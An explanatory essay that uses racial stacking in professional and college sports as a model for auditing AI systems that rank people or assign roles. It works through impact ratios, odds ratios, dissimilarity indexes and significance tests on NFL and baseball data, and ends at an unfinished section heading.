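# Racial stacking in team sports as a model for auditing AI systems that assign roles or rank people

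## Racial stacking in sport and bias audits of AI

Racial stacking is the over-representation of a racial or ethnic group in some playing positions of a team sport and its under-representation in others. The classic figures come from a count of major league baseball players from 1956 to 1967, which the sociologists John Loy and Joseph McElvogue published in 1970. Black players made up 19.5% of the total, but only 5.6% of catchers and 32.1% of outfielders, according to the summary in *Major League Player Ethnicity, Participation, and Fielding Position, 1946-2018* (Pavitt, 2020).

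A catcher crouches behind the batter, receives the ball from his teammate the pitcher, and signals which kind of throw should come next. He is the only fielder with the whole field in front of him. Outfielders stand far from the batter and chase down long hits.

American football has a similar contrast. The quarterback takes the ball at the start of almost every attacking play and then throws it, hands it to a teammate or runs with it. He also announces the play to his teammates and can change it when he sees how the defense has lined up. The running back starts beside or behind the quarterback, takes the ball from him and runs at the defense. Otherwise, he blocks opponents or makes himself available for a short pass. According to *Economic Discrimination in Professional Sports*, a survey from the early 1970s by the economist Scully, Black players made up 37% of professional football players,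 57% of running backs and 1% of quarterbacks in the 1971 season.

Sociologists call a position central when it involves much interaction with teammates or much control over play. Quarterback and catcher are the standard cases.

### How the idea developed

Research on central positions began with promotion, not race. In 1963 the sociologist Oscar Grusky found that baseball's field managers, who run a team during games, more often came from playing positions that involved a lot of interaction. *Effects of Formal Structure on Managerial Recruitment* (Loy, Curtis and Hillen, 1987) found the same tendency, though considerably weaker, in Japanese professional clubs over a 40-year period. Since the game is much the same in both countries, the difference suggests that clubs' promotion habits matter as well as the demands of the position. In either case, a group that seldom plays high-interaction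 positions such as catcher may also seldom become managers.

Aaron Rosenblatt brought race into the discussion in 1967, observing that Black players were under-represented as pitchers and over-represented as outfielders in every season from 1953 through 1965. In Scully's summary, Rosenblatt argued that infielders make decisions and lead, that outfielders do little of either, and that prejudice made teams reluctant to give Black players positions of leadership. Rosenblatt saw a further difficulty with pitching because the pitcher largely controls a face-to-face confrontation in which racial conflict could start.

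Loy and McElvogue joined the two lines of work by arguing that, in both football and baseball, the share of Black players in a position falls as the position's centrality rises. In baseball, assists are a rough measure of interaction. A fielder earns an assist by handling the ball before a teammate completes an out. Official scoring gives the catcher no assist on a strikeout, but Loy and McElvogue assumed that it should. Pavitt notes that, with this adjustment, ranking positions from most to fewest assists gives exactly the same order as ranking them from the smallest to the largest share of Black players.

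A perfect match is striking, but without the adjustment, catchers, who have the most extreme figure, would rank lower. The order also resembles baseball writer Bill James's well-known ranking of positions by how hard they are to field. The figures therefore fit an explanation based on fielding difficulty nearly as well as one based on interaction.

Scully reprints a second set of shares, which the researchers Anthony Pascal and Leonard Rapping compiled for the 1968 season. These are hard to reconcile with the earlier shares.

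| Position | Black share, 1956–1967 (Loy and McElvogue) | Black share, 1968 (Pascal and Rapping) |
|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 5.6% | 12% |
| Shortstop | 9.3% | 26% |
| Second base | 10.3% | 30% |
| Third base | 18% | 14% |
| First base | 19.4% | 40% |
| Outfield | 32.1% | 53% |
| All players | 19.5% | 22% |

The figures for catchers and outfielders fit the centrality argument in both columns. Those for shortstop and second base, the two positions in the middle of the infield, do not, because Black players were over-represented at both in the 1968 count. The columns cover different periods, which accounts for some of the gap. Some of it may also reflect differences in whom each study counted as Black. Pavitt complains that some of the early studies failed to separate Hispanic players from Black and white ones, and Hispanic players were already at least slightly over-represented in the middle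 infield. The claim that segregation follows centrality is best supported for the positions at the two ends of the table.

Researchers also define "stacking" differently. Pavitt quotes one definition of it as the assignment of a position on the basis of race or ethnicity, which already assumes the cause. Nobis and Lazaridou (2022), in *Racist Stacking in Professional Soccer in Germany*, treat it as a type of institutional racism, in which racist assumptions are part of the daily routine of sports organizations. A plainer usage, in which stacking is only the uneven pattern and whether stereotyping causes it is a separate question, suits an auditor better, because counting positions can establish the pattern but not whether it comes from stereotyping or from something else, such as training costs, role models or body size.

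Stacking has persisted since those first counts, and it also occurs outside the United States. Nobis and Lazaridou examined the 36 clubs in the top two divisions of German men's soccer in 2020/21. Roughly 20% of all players and 37% of wingers were Black, but none of the 121 goalkeepers were, according to figures in a student thesis, *No Room For Racism in the Premier League* (Boykoff, 2024). In *The Paradox of Integration*, Marquez-Velarde et al. (2023) followed 20,357 National Football League (NFL) players from 1960 to 2020 and found lasting segregation in high-prestige positions. In 2020, Pavitt wrote that baseball's major leagues had no African American catchers.

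That last fact is partly due to what happens well below the major leagues. Baseball Prospectus' *Why Are There No Black Catchers?* explains that many players give up catching in the minor leagues, but very few take it up. A player who isn't signed as a catcher will almost certainly never become one. An early decision about position can therefore shape a whole career, even if every later decision is fair.

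### Systems that rank people and systems that give them roles

Employers now use software to decide whom to hire and where to place them, the same two decisions a baseball club makes about players. A ranking system scores people, or sorts them into better and worse candidates for an opening. For example, the hiring company Pymetrics has applicants play games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, focus and generosity, then uses algorithms to sort them into "recommend" and "do not recommend" (Stanford University, 2026). A role-assigning system decides or recommends which job, task or position a person gets, rather than whether they are accepted. For example, a program could read the files of newly hired warehouse staff and send some to the packing line and others to train as shift supervisors.

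A bias audit tests whether a system's outputs differ by group, and by how much. It usually starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive a given outcome. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio, which New York City's law on automated hiring tools also uses. A ratio of 1 means the two groups receive the outcome at the same rate.

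The result depends heavily on which outcome the auditor picks, because a company can hire two groups at the same rate and still give them different jobs. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the warehouse, and it hires 40 from each. Both selection rates are 40%, so the impact ratio is 1 and an audit of hiring shows no disparity. Now suppose the program sends 20 of the new staff from group A to supervisor training, but only 5 from group B. Among the people hired, the selection rates for training are 50% and 12.5%, and the impact ratio is 0.25.

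Baseball's catchers come out almost the same. Roster figures run the other way round from selection rates, since they give the share of catchers who were Black and not the share of Black players who caught, but converting them takes one step. Black players filled 5.6% of the catching places while making up 19.5% of the players. Everyone else filled 94.4% of the places while making up 80.5%. The number of catchers cancels out, and the impact ratio for Black players is

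(5.6 ÷ 19.5) ÷ (94.4 ÷ 80.5) ≈ 0.24.

The disadvantage reverses in the outfield, where everyone else has an impact ratio of about 0.51. Both calculations assume that the 19.5% and the position figures describe the same pool of players.

The Black share of major league players rose steadily, from 7.5% in 1954 to 24.5% in 1970, and Pittsburgh fielded an all-Black team on September 1, 1971. Scully argued that these gains did not amount to a general widening of opportunity, because so many of them were in the outfield. Between 1960 and 1971, the Black share rose from 32.5% to 61.7% among outfielders, but only from 6.7% to 9.6% among pitchers. Figures on admission to the league alone would not have shown this difference.

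Hiring software raises a version of the same problem. A study of Pymetrics used records from 2018 to 2022 covering nearly 2,000 positions and over 4 million applications. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results showed racial disparities. This figure counts applications to the affected positions, not applicants who lost a job because of bias. The disparities appeared in some positions and not in others, so a single average across all positions could obscure them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* gives the general rule that an audit has to match the use of the system, so an audit of a system that assigns roles has to count the roles it assigns.

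Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer written requests, may show role-shaped bias when asked to rate or assign people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 LLMs on texts containing names that readers associate with different racial groups. Eighteen rated texts with Black-associated names as more aggressive. With Asian-associated names, 17 rated the person as more intelligent, but 18 rated the person as less confident and 18 as less sociable.

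The result for Asian names most resembles stacking. A model that rates members of a group as clever but unsure of themselves might recommend them for analysis and pass them over for leadership. Their average score across all traits could still look ordinary, whereas a uniform bias against the group would push its members down every ranking. Törnberg tested judgments about text, not job assignments, so the effect on roles is an inference that an audit of a role-assigning system could check.

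### Limits of the comparison

No published work appears to apply stacking research to auditing AI systems, so the link is an argument by analogy rather than an established method.

The most closely related papers use the same material for other purposes. *Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts* (2019) looks for racial bias in the words that broadcasters use about players. Stacking complicates this because commentators describe what a player does, which depends on his position, and the positions are racially skewed. Even the word "strong" can mislead, because it may come from "strong safety", the name of a defensive position. Analyzing positions separately did not disentangle race from position in the paper's early experiments. An auditor who reads an AI system's written comments on staff in different jobs is likely to face the same problem.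 *What's in a Name?* (2024) is closer to AI auditing. It tests how language models respond to names associated with different races and genders, and sport is one of its scenarios, but it compares answers about differently named people, not the positions that a whole group ends up in.

Sport never produced formal audits either. Outside researchers studied stacking using whatever records they could get, and clubs had no obligation to commission a count or respond to one. Outsiders also assigned the racial categories. Those who compiled Pavitt's data used a 1954 register and internet sources when they could and otherwise judged from photographs. Rosters also show only where players ended up, leaving out the people clubs never signed and the reasoning of the scouts and coaches who made the choices.

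The pattern may also have a different source. Stacking built up over decades from the separate decisions of many coaches, scouts and players, whereas a single hiring model can make the same sort of decision for many employers at once. According to Stanford University, Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the Pymetrics study, points out that employers sometimes use the same tools. A skew in one widely used model could therefore spread further than any one coach's prejudice. It should also be easier to test for than a baseball manager's bias was in 1960, because an auditor can submit the same application to a model twice with only the name changed.

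Baseball positions are also easier to compare than jobs in most workplaces. Every team has fielded one catcher and three outfielders for over a century, so researchers could compare clubs and decades without first having to agree on what the positions were. Job titles vary between companies, and two people with the same title may do different work.

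## Choosing the roles, their value and the groups to compare

Before counting who gets which role, an auditor has to decide what to treat as a separate role, which roles are worth having and who belongs to which group. Sports researchers made these choices differently, and some of their findings depended on which choices they made.

### How finely to divide roles

People in the same position can do different jobs, and a count of positions won't show the difference. In *Racial Tasking and the College Quarterback* (2014), Trevor Bopp and Michael Sagas compared how often Black and white quarterbacks in top-level college football ran with the ball and how often they threw it. According to the summary in *Chasing Stars* (Corr, Bopp and colleagues, 2023), Black quarterbacks ran significantly more often and white quarterbacks threw significantly more often. Bopp and Sagas called this racial tasking,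 meaning that people in the same position get different tasks according to race.

Berri and Simmons (2009), in *Race and the Evaluation of Signal Callers in the National Football League*, studied 309 quarterbacks who attempted at least 100 passes in a season between 1971 and 2006. Black quarterbacks ran on 11.3% of their plays and white quarterbacks on 6.7%. This gap seems unlikely to come only from a few unusual runners raising the average of a small group (28 of the 309 were Black), because Black quarterbacks ran more often per game than the white average in 84.1% of their seasons.

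Bopp and Sagas defined racial tasking as a function of prejudice about what minority athletes can do, as Turick and Bopp (2016) report in *A Current Analysis of Black Head Football Coaches and Offensive Coordinators*. But a gap in tasks doesn't establish prejudice, since a coach might call more running plays for a quarterback because he is fast. In *The conceptualization of racial tasking*, Bopp, Vadeboncoeur and Turick (2020) later set out four conditions: the people hold similar positions, they differ in race, their tasks differ in a way that serves several parties' interests, and the arrangement helps or hurts their career prospects. Staffing records can show who does what under the same job title, but finding out how those tasks affect a career takes years of follow-up.

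The pattern can also change. Andscape's *Black quarterbacks have historically rushed the most in the NFL. Not anymore* reports that the four quarterbacks with the most running yards in the 2025 season were white, for the first time in more than 30 years. Half of the quarterbacks who started the season's opening games were Black, a record. Injuries to two leading Black runners partly explain why white quarterbacks led in running yards, but teams had also come to value quarterbacks who can run. An auditor who relied on the 1971–2006 figures would be looking for a gap that may have since closed or reversed.

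Coaches with the same title can have different tasks too. Assistant coaches in college football spend much of their time recruiting high-school players. Corr and colleagues examined 3,162 players who signed with the richest group of college programs in 2019 and 2020. Black coaches were the main recruiters of 44.4% of these players, but of 67.4% of the running backs and only 18.5% of the quarterbacks. Some of this difference probably arises because programs often have coaches recruit for the positions they teach.

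Broad categories can also hide a whole set of roles. Special teams are the units that play during kicks and kick returns, and many of their members are reserves whom a roster lists under another position. In *Racial Stacking Among Special Teams Units in American College Football*, Coutts and van Rheenen (2021) used media guides and game film to record the race of players in every special-teams position at all twelve schools in the Pac-12 conference from 2016 to 2018. They found stacking within these units as well, which earlier researchers could not have seen because they had counted only the regular offense and defense.

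Suppose a company has 40 customer service agents, 20 from group A and 20 from group B, and software assigns their work each day. Counting job titles would show no difference between the groups. But if group A's agents spend 30% of their hours training new staff and group B's spend 10%, with the rest spent on complaints, the two groups don't have the same job. An audit can detect this difference by measuring how agents with the same title divide their working time, much as Berri and Simmons measured running as a share of plays.

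Finer categories have a cost, because small roles can look segregated by chance. Suppose half the staff belong to each group and the software fills every task with five people at random. The chance that all five come from the same group is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16.

Across 20 such tasks, an auditor should expect about one to be all A or all B even though the software ignores group. Someone who chooses the categories after seeing the results can nearly always find a gap or make one disappear, so it is better to write the categories down beforehand.

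It also matters when the auditor records the role. Society Today's *Tackling Racism in the NFL* describes a distinction between sorting, the first allocation of people to positions, and moves that happen after hiring. Marquez-Velarde et al. cite Terrelle Pryor as one example. He was a successful college quarterback who later became a wide receiver, a player who runs downfield to catch passes. A roster from late in his professional career would list him only as a receiver. An audit of a role-assigning system therefore needs the system's original recommendation as well as the person's current job.

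### Which roles are better

Sports researchers first ranked positions by their place on the field, which is easy to observe but a rough guide to importance. The quarterback and the running back would rank close together by distance from the middle of the formation, even though the quarterback directs the play and the running back mostly carries it out.

Counting interactions is closer to what the early researchers cared about, but the count depends on its scoring rule. For instance, Loy and McElvogue found a perfect match between interaction and race only because they credited catchers with assists for strikeouts, a defensible but unofficial choice. An auditor who ranks jobs by the number of messages people exchange would similarly have to decide whether to count automatic notifications, and should check whether the ranking stays the same either way.

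Harry Edwards argued in *Sociology of Sport* (1973) that a central position matters only because it usually brings leadership and control over the outcome. This fits the quarterback well. It also applies easily to an office, where the person who can approve a budget or change a plan may be at the edge of the communication network.

Pay depends on what employers choose to measure and reward, so it is less objective than it looks. The NFL's official quarterback rating uses completed passes, passing yards, touchdown passes and interceptions, and gives no credit for running. From 1994 to 2006, white quarterbacks averaged 79.67 on this rating and Black quarterbacks 79.08. Berri and Simmons also used a broader score, which counts passing and running yards, then subtracts yards lost when the quarterback is tackled before throwing, three points for each play and 30 for each turnover. On that score,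 Black quarterbacks averaged 60.3 per game and white quarterbacks 56.4. Berri and Simmons also modelled salaries from 1995 to 2006 and found that teams did not pay quarterbacks for running ability.

So Black quarterbacks did more of a task that helped their teams but didn't count toward the official rating or earn them higher salaries. The same could happen in a company that feeds performance scores into a system that assigns roles. If the scores cover sales but not training new colleagues, whoever does most of the training will look less productive and may get worse roles.

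Positions also differ in injury risk. Marquez-Velarde et al. cite a four-season study that recorded over 400 injuries among wide receivers and defenders (linebackers and safeties), compared with 73 among quarterbacks and 27 among kickers. These raw counts exaggerate the difference in risk per player, because a team usually has several receivers on the field but only one quarterback. For the same reason, a workplace audit should divide accidents by hours worked.

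Marquez-Velarde et al. analyzed career length with Poisson regression, a model for counts in which *e* raised to the power of a coefficient gives a ratio of expected counts. The coefficient for running backs, with kickers and punters as the baseline, is −0.404, and e^(−0.404) ≈ 0.67. A running back's expected career was therefore about a third shorter than that of a kicker or punter of the same race and era. The ratio for quarterbacks is about 0.98, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

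In the same model, Black players' careers are about 9% longer than white players'. The model compares players in the same position, so this figure excludes any effect of being in a position with short careers. Auditors who adjust for job title before comparing pay or promotion can miss unfairness in the same way, because the titles may have been assigned unfairly.

A role's value also includes the later roles it leads to. Harrison, Mebane and colleagues (2025), in *The situation with modern leadership stacking*, trace the hiring of Black head coaches, general managers and team presidents in the NFL, and argue that channeling players into particular positions hurts their later chances of becoming coaches and executives. Pitts (2022), in *What Does the Data Tell Us About Black Coaches, the NFL*, reports that of the 32 head coaches who began the 2021 season, 12 were former quarterbacks and none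 were former running backs. Pitts and his colleagues also studied all 267 coordinators, the assistants who run a team's offense or defense, from 2003 to 2020. Having played quarterback in college raised a coordinator's probability of becoming a head coach by nearly 10 percent.

Playing position appears to account for some of the shortage of Black coaches, but probably not all of it, and researchers disagree about how much. A University of Georgia study of college football, described in Inside Higher Ed, attributed the shortage partly to position and concluded that "race is important in channeling, but not necessarily racism." Pitts found that Black coordinators were less likely to be promoted from 2018 to 2020, after allowing for the positions they had played and coached, but found no such gap from 2003 to 2017. He calls the later gap consistent with discrimination but not concrete proof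 of it.

A task can also be valuable to an employer and do little for the person who performs it. In the study by Corr and colleagues, Black coaches brought in slightly better recruits than white coaches, averaging 3.42 stars out of five against 3.32. Yet white coaches, who made up 53% of all coaches at these programs, held 73% of the head coach and coordinator jobs. Turick and Bopp suggest that coaches hired mainly to recruit may get less practice in strategy, so administrators may see them as knowing less about the game.

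The same role can rank very differently on these measures. A kicker, for example, comes on for only a few plays and works with few teammates, so he ranks low on place and interaction, but he ranks high on safety and career length. His control over the outcome is hard to score because he plays so little but can win a game with a late field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points.

Nearly all NFL kickers and punters have been white. This fits the usual pattern of white players holding the better positions if we judge positions by injuries and career length, but not if we judge them by centrality. Marquez-Velarde et al. group kickers with quarterbacks as segregated "high-prestige positions", a description that suits quarterbacks much better than kickers.

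No measure settles the matter alone, and each has a rough equivalent at work.

| Measure in sport | Workplace equivalent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the field | Position in the reporting structure | Authority that the chart doesn't record |
| Interactions | Messages, meetings and handovers | Conversations, and whether contact brings influence |
| Control over outcomes | Power to approve spending or change plans | Rare decisions with large effects |
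| Pay | Starting pay, raises and bonuses | Useful work that nobody measures |
| Injury risk | Accidents, strain and night shifts per hour worked | Harm that appears years later |
| Career length | Time in the job or the company | People who stay because they can't move up |
| Access to coaching | Share promoted to management within a set period | Promotions that come after the period ends |

For most role-assigning systems, pay and later promotion are probably the best measures to start with, since they matter to workers and companies already record them. For physical jobs, the audit should also include injury rates. As with the categories, the auditor should choose the measures before seeing which group holds which job, and publish the results for every measure chosen.

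### Who belongs to which group

Most of the sports datasets record how a player looked to someone else. Corr and colleagues classified coaches and recruits by race from images on team and recruiting websites. Each researcher coded every person separately, and then they compared notes until they agreed. This method settles doubtful cases but can't reveal an error that all the coders share. They dropped 13 coaches and 90 recruits who did not fit either "Black" or "white".

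The database behind the study by Marquez-Velarde et al. drew on many more sources. Its compilers used players' own statements where they could find them, along with biographies, birthplaces, a census list of Latino surnames, trading cards, team photographs and game footage. For players who began before their leagues integrated, they relied partly on institutions, counting a man who had played at a historically Black college as Black. For its analysis, the study merged the original 20 categories into three and counted players with both Black and other ancestry as Black.

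There is a good argument for judging race by appearance when the question is how coaches treated players, because coaches judged by appearance too. But some of these methods could bias the results. For the first years after integration, the compilers counted some players as white unless they appeared on a reliable list of known Black players, so any mistakes would mostly have been Black players counted as white. They also excluded men whose race they couldn't determine. Many of these were replacements from the 1987 players' strike, who probably had short careers, so excluding them could affect a study of career length.

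Game footage can also bias how coders classify players by race, because it shows each player's position. Someone who expects quarterbacks to be white might classify an ambiguous-looking quarterback as white, and the data would then appear to confirm the expectation. An auditor can avoid this by having people assign group labels without seeing the system's recommendations.

Merging groups can distort a comparison more than misclassifying individuals. According to Pavitt, Hispanic players have been over-represented at shortstop since the mid-1950s and at second base since the mid-1960s, while Black players have been concentrated in the outfield. An early study that combined the two groups averaged opposite patterns. The invented figures below show how completely this can hide a gap.

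| Group | Players | Infielders | Share in the infield |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Black | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Black and Hispanic combined | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Comparing white players with everyone else gives an impact ratio of exactly 1, even though Black players reach the infield at half the white rate. Adding the Hispanic players to the white group would raise that group's rate to 45%, which would make the Black disadvantage look larger than it is against white players alone.

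Even a correctly separated group may be too broad. Pavitt mentions figures from a 1969 issue of *Ebony* magazine, later reprinted by Scully, that imply darker-skinned Black players were more likely to be outfielders. Comparing Black players with white players would not have shown this. But splitting groups further brings back the problem of small numbers. An auditor who can't calculate a reliable rate for a small group should at least report how many people were in it.

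AI audits can get group labels from the people themselves, from an estimate or from names. Self-report is usually best for finding out whether outcomes differ between groups, since people generally know their own identity better than an observer does. Its main weakness is missing answers. Applicants who expect unfair treatment may leave the question blank, and if the system also treats them differently, the audit will miss part of the gap. Self-report also doesn't show whether the system could detect someone's group, since a person may identify as Black without anything in the application suggesting it.

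When a company has no self-reports, an auditor can estimate race from other records. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with the population of the area where a person lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the final step is to scale the results for all the groups so that they add up to 1. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. It works poorly for Black Americans in mostly white neighborhoods, because Black and white Americans share many surnames and the address lowers the estimated probability that these residents are Black. They may also differ in income and education from those the method identifies correctly.

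Random errors in the labels usually make groups look more alike. Take two groups of equal size, with true selection rates of 40% and 28%. Their impact ratio is 0.70, which falls short under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the auditor puts a random 20% of each group in the other one, the apparent rates become

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 28% = 37.6%

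0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 40% = 30.4%

and the ratio rises to about 0.81. The warning disappears although the system has not changed. Checking the estimates against self-reports from even a modest sample would show how large the errors are and whether they are really random.

Names are most useful for testing whether a system reacts to a sign of group membership, as paired tests do. A name can also suggest age, religion or social class, so a reaction to it may not be a reaction to race alone. Testers tend to pick names that readers strongly associate with one group, but many real applicants have names that don't clearly suggest any group. The effect in a test may therefore differ in size from the gap among real applicants. If a system scores video interviews, it also receives the applicant's face and voice, which stay the same when testers change the name.

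## Measuring how unevenly groups are spread across roles

Once an auditor has chosen the roles and groups, the counting takes only simple arithmetic, but different measures can make a gap in the same counts look large or small. The NFL study by Marquez-Velarde et al. is useful for comparing these measures because it covers every position and gives the number of players behind each percentage.

### Sixty years of football positions

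The study includes men who appeared in at least one regular-season or playoff game from 1960 to 2020. Marquez-Velarde et al. sorted them into nine positions, and into five eras by the year of their first game. Each player counts once, so someone who appeared in a single game has the same weight as a fifteen-year starter. The sample included 12,121 Black players, 8,070 white players and 166 Latino players.

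The table shows how the Black and white players were spread across roles. The percentages are shares of each group, so each set adds up to 100%. The last column gives the impact ratio and the group with the lower rate.

| Position | Black players | White players | Difference (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive back | 3,109 (25.7%) | 658 (8.2%) | +17.5 | 0.32 (white) |
| Defensive line | 1,928 (15.9%) | 1,081 (13.4%) | +2.5 | 0.84 (white) |
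| Kicker or punter | 19 (0.2%) | 579 (7.2%) | −7.0 | 0.02 (Black) |
| Linebacker | 1,635 (13.5%) | 1,197 (14.8%) | −1.3 | 0.91 (Black) |
| Offensive line | 1,002 (8.3%) | 2,155 (26.7%) | −18.4 | 0.31 (Black) |
| Quarterback | 93 (0.8%) | 711 (8.8%) | −8.0 | 0.09 (Black) |
| Running back | 1,921 (15.8%) | 543 (6.7%) | +9.1 | 0.42 (white) |
| Tight end | 512 (4.2%) | 674 (8.4%) | −4.1 | 0.51 (Black) |
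| Wide receiver | 1,902 (15.7%) | 472 (5.8%) | +9.8 | 0.37 (white) |

Defensive backs are the fast players who cover the other team's receivers. Offensive linemen block for the quarterback, and tight ends both block and catch passes.

Marquez-Velarde et al. describe three patterns over time. Defensive backs, defensive linemen, linebackers, running backs and wide receivers went from mostly white to mostly Black. Quarterbacks, kickers and punters stayed mostly white. Tight ends and offensive linemen went from mostly white to fairly evenly mixed, which the study calls integration.

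It is unclear whether all the positions in the first pattern started out mostly white. Society Today's summary of the same study describes running backs, wide receivers and defensive backs as already majority-Black, or nearly so, by 1960. If that is right, the shift from white to Black happened mainly on the defensive line and at linebacker.

The third pattern has a bigger problem, because the whole league was changing too. Black players made up 15.0% of offensive linemen in the 1960s and 44.0% in 2014–2020, which looks like steady progress. Over the same period, however, their share of all new players rose from 26.4% to 74.3%. The conversion used earlier for baseball's catchers turns these figures into impact ratios:

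1960–1969: (15.0 ÷ 26.4) ÷ (85.0 ÷ 73.1) ≈ 0.49

2014–2020: (44.0 ÷ 74.3) ÷ (54.4 ÷ 24.4) ≈ 0.27

In the 1960s, a Black player was about half as likely as a white player to be an offensive lineman. By the last era he was about a quarter as likely, even though the position had become more racially mixed. These estimates assume that the figures for linemen, like those for the league, sort players by their first season.

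The study places linebackers among the "hyper-segregated" positions because most of them are now Black, but over the whole period Black players were slightly less likely than white players to be linebackers. One group can fill most of a role simply because it makes up most of the workforce, so an auditor should compare the makeup of each role with that of the pool of people who could have been given it, not with an even split.

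### Comparing one role at a time

The impact ratio for quarterbacks divides the Black selection rate by the white one:

(93 ÷ 12,121) ÷ (711 ÷ 8,070) = 0.77% ÷ 8.8% ≈ 0.09.

For defensive backs, white players have the lower rate, so the ratio is reversed (8.2% ÷ 25.7% ≈ 0.32). An auditor therefore has to state which group has the lower rate. Only linebackers and defensive linemen pass the four-fifths rule.

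The ratio is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how many people a gap affects. The ratio is much lower for quarterbacks (0.09) than for the offensive line (0.31), but the difference in percentage points is more than twice as large on the offensive line because many more men play there. For a company, a very low ratio in a role with three openings a year may matter less than a moderate one in a role that takes a quarter of new staff. It could matter more if those openings lead to senior management.

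The ratio also changes if the auditor counts the people left out of a role instead of those placed in it. Among Black players, 99.2% were not quarterbacks, compared with 91.2% of white players. Dividing the lower figure by the higher gives 0.92, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule. Someone who wanted a system to look fair could therefore report exclusion rates for scarce roles instead of selection rates.

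The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who got it divided by the number who didn't. For quarterbacks,

(93 ÷ 12,028) ÷ (711 ÷ 7,359) ≈ 0.08.

Reversing the comparison gives an odds ratio of 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 for the same gap. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, also produces odds ratios directly, which makes it easy to adjust them for other factors.

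The disadvantage of odds ratios is that people read them as comparisons of probabilities. When a role is rare in both groups, the odds ratio is close to the impact ratio, as 0.08 and 0.09 are here. The difference grows as the role becomes more common. In the earlier warehouse example, with training rates of 50% and 12.5%, the impact ratio was 0.25 but the odds ratio is about 0.14. A manager who hears that group B has "86% lower odds" will probably think its members are 86% less likely to get the training, when they are 75% less likely.

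### One figure for all the roles

An audit of a system that fills nine roles produces nine ratios for each pair of groups. The index of dissimilarity combines them into one number. For Black and white players it is

D = ½ × Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|,

where bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white players in position i, B and W are the totals for each group, and Σ means adding up over all the positions. The vertical bars mean that every difference counts as positive. Using the differences in the table, in percentage points,

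D = ½ × (17.5 + 2.5 + 7.0 + 1.3 + 18.4 + 8.0 + 9.1 + 4.1 + 9.8) ≈ 39 points, or 0.39.

The formula includes the ½ because a surplus in one position means a shortage in another, so the sum counts each displaced player twice. The index is 0 when the two groups are spread identically across positions and 1 when they never share a position. At 0.39, about 39% of the Black players would have had to change positions for their spread to match that of the white players. This is a thought experiment, since teams could not use that many more quarterbacks and offensive linemen.

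The index is useful for tracking one system over time or comparing two versions of it on the same applicants. But it doesn't show which group has the better roles. If Black and white players had swapped distributions across positions, D would still be 0.39. The index also gives no extra weight to important positions. Quarterbacks contribute 8.0 points, about a tenth of the sum and less than half as much as either defensive backs or offensive linemen.

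The index also depends on how finely the auditor divides the roles. Combining the nine positions into offense, defense and kicking cuts D from 0.39 to about 0.19. On offense, the surplus of Black running backs and receivers cancels out much of the shortage of Black quarterbacks and linemen. Two companies' indexes are therefore comparable only if both use similar categories, and a company could lower its index by reporting departments instead of jobs.

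### Checking whether chance could explain the gap

Some gaps are due to chance, as the earlier example of five-person tasks showed. A chi-square test compares the actual counts with those that would result if every role had the same mix of groups as the whole pool:

χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² ÷ expected.

Black players make up 60.0% of the Black and white players combined, so we would expect about 483 of the 804 quarterbacks among them to be Black, but only 93 were. This cell adds (93 − 483)² ÷ 483 ≈ 315 to χ². The total for all 18 cells (nine positions for each of two groups) is about 4,340. If position had nothing to do with race, χ² would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a believable explanation.

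This doesn't mean that every gap is large, since χ² grows with the number of people. The same percentages in a league a hundredth of the size would give a χ² of about 43. In a dataset this big, even small differences are statistically significant. For example, Marquez-Velarde et al. report a modest gap for Black linebackers, with an odds ratio of 0.87 after adjusting for era, but the p-value of 0.002 means it is very unlikely to be a fluke. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least that large if the true gap were zero.

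Most companies have the opposite problem. Suppose a small warehouse employs 12 people, six from group A and six from group B, and its software picks four people, all from group A, for supervisor training. The chi-square test relies on an approximation that works badly when expected counts are as low as two, as they are here, so its p-value of about 0.014 is less reliable evidence of a difference than it looks.

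A permutation test doesn't need the approximation. The auditor leaves the training places where they are, shuffles the group labels among the 12 people and recalculates the index of dissimilarity. After doing this many times, the auditor checks how often the shuffled index is at least as high as the real one. In a case this small it is possible to count every arrangement. There are 495 ways to choose four people from 12, and 15 of them take all four from group A. Another 15 take all four from group B, which would be just as uneven, so the p-value is

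30 ÷ 495 ≈ 0.06.

That is four times the chi-square figure and no longer below the usual cutoff of 0.05. This still doesn't show that the software is fair, because with 12 people even a heavily biased system might not produce a clear result. The auditor could wait for more decisions or submit many test applications.

The same shuffling also shows that chance alone raises the index in small groups. The index here is 0.67, but choosing four people at random would give 0.20 on average. An auditor who expects a fair system to score zero will find segregation in almost every small team.

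The auditor should decide what to shuffle based on how the decisions were made. If the software assigns the same 12 people to tasks every day for a month, the auditor should shuffle the group labels between people and keep each person's whole month together, because the hundreds of assignments still involve only 12 workers. If a company has several sites with different mixes of staff, the auditor should shuffle labels only within each site. In the football data, labels would likewise be shuffled within eras.

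Small numbers also limit what the football study can show about Latino players. Eleven of the 166 Latino players were quarterbacks, or 6.6%, compared with 8.8% of white players. The odds ratio adjusted for era is 0.70, but its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.35 to 1.23. Latino players' odds of being quarterbacks might have been about a third of white players' odds, or somewhat higher. The result is much clearer for kickers and punters, where Latino players had about three times the odds of white players and the bottom of the interval is above 2. The index of 0.39 compares only Black and white players, so it reflects none of these differences.

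### How a correct table becomes a wrong sentence

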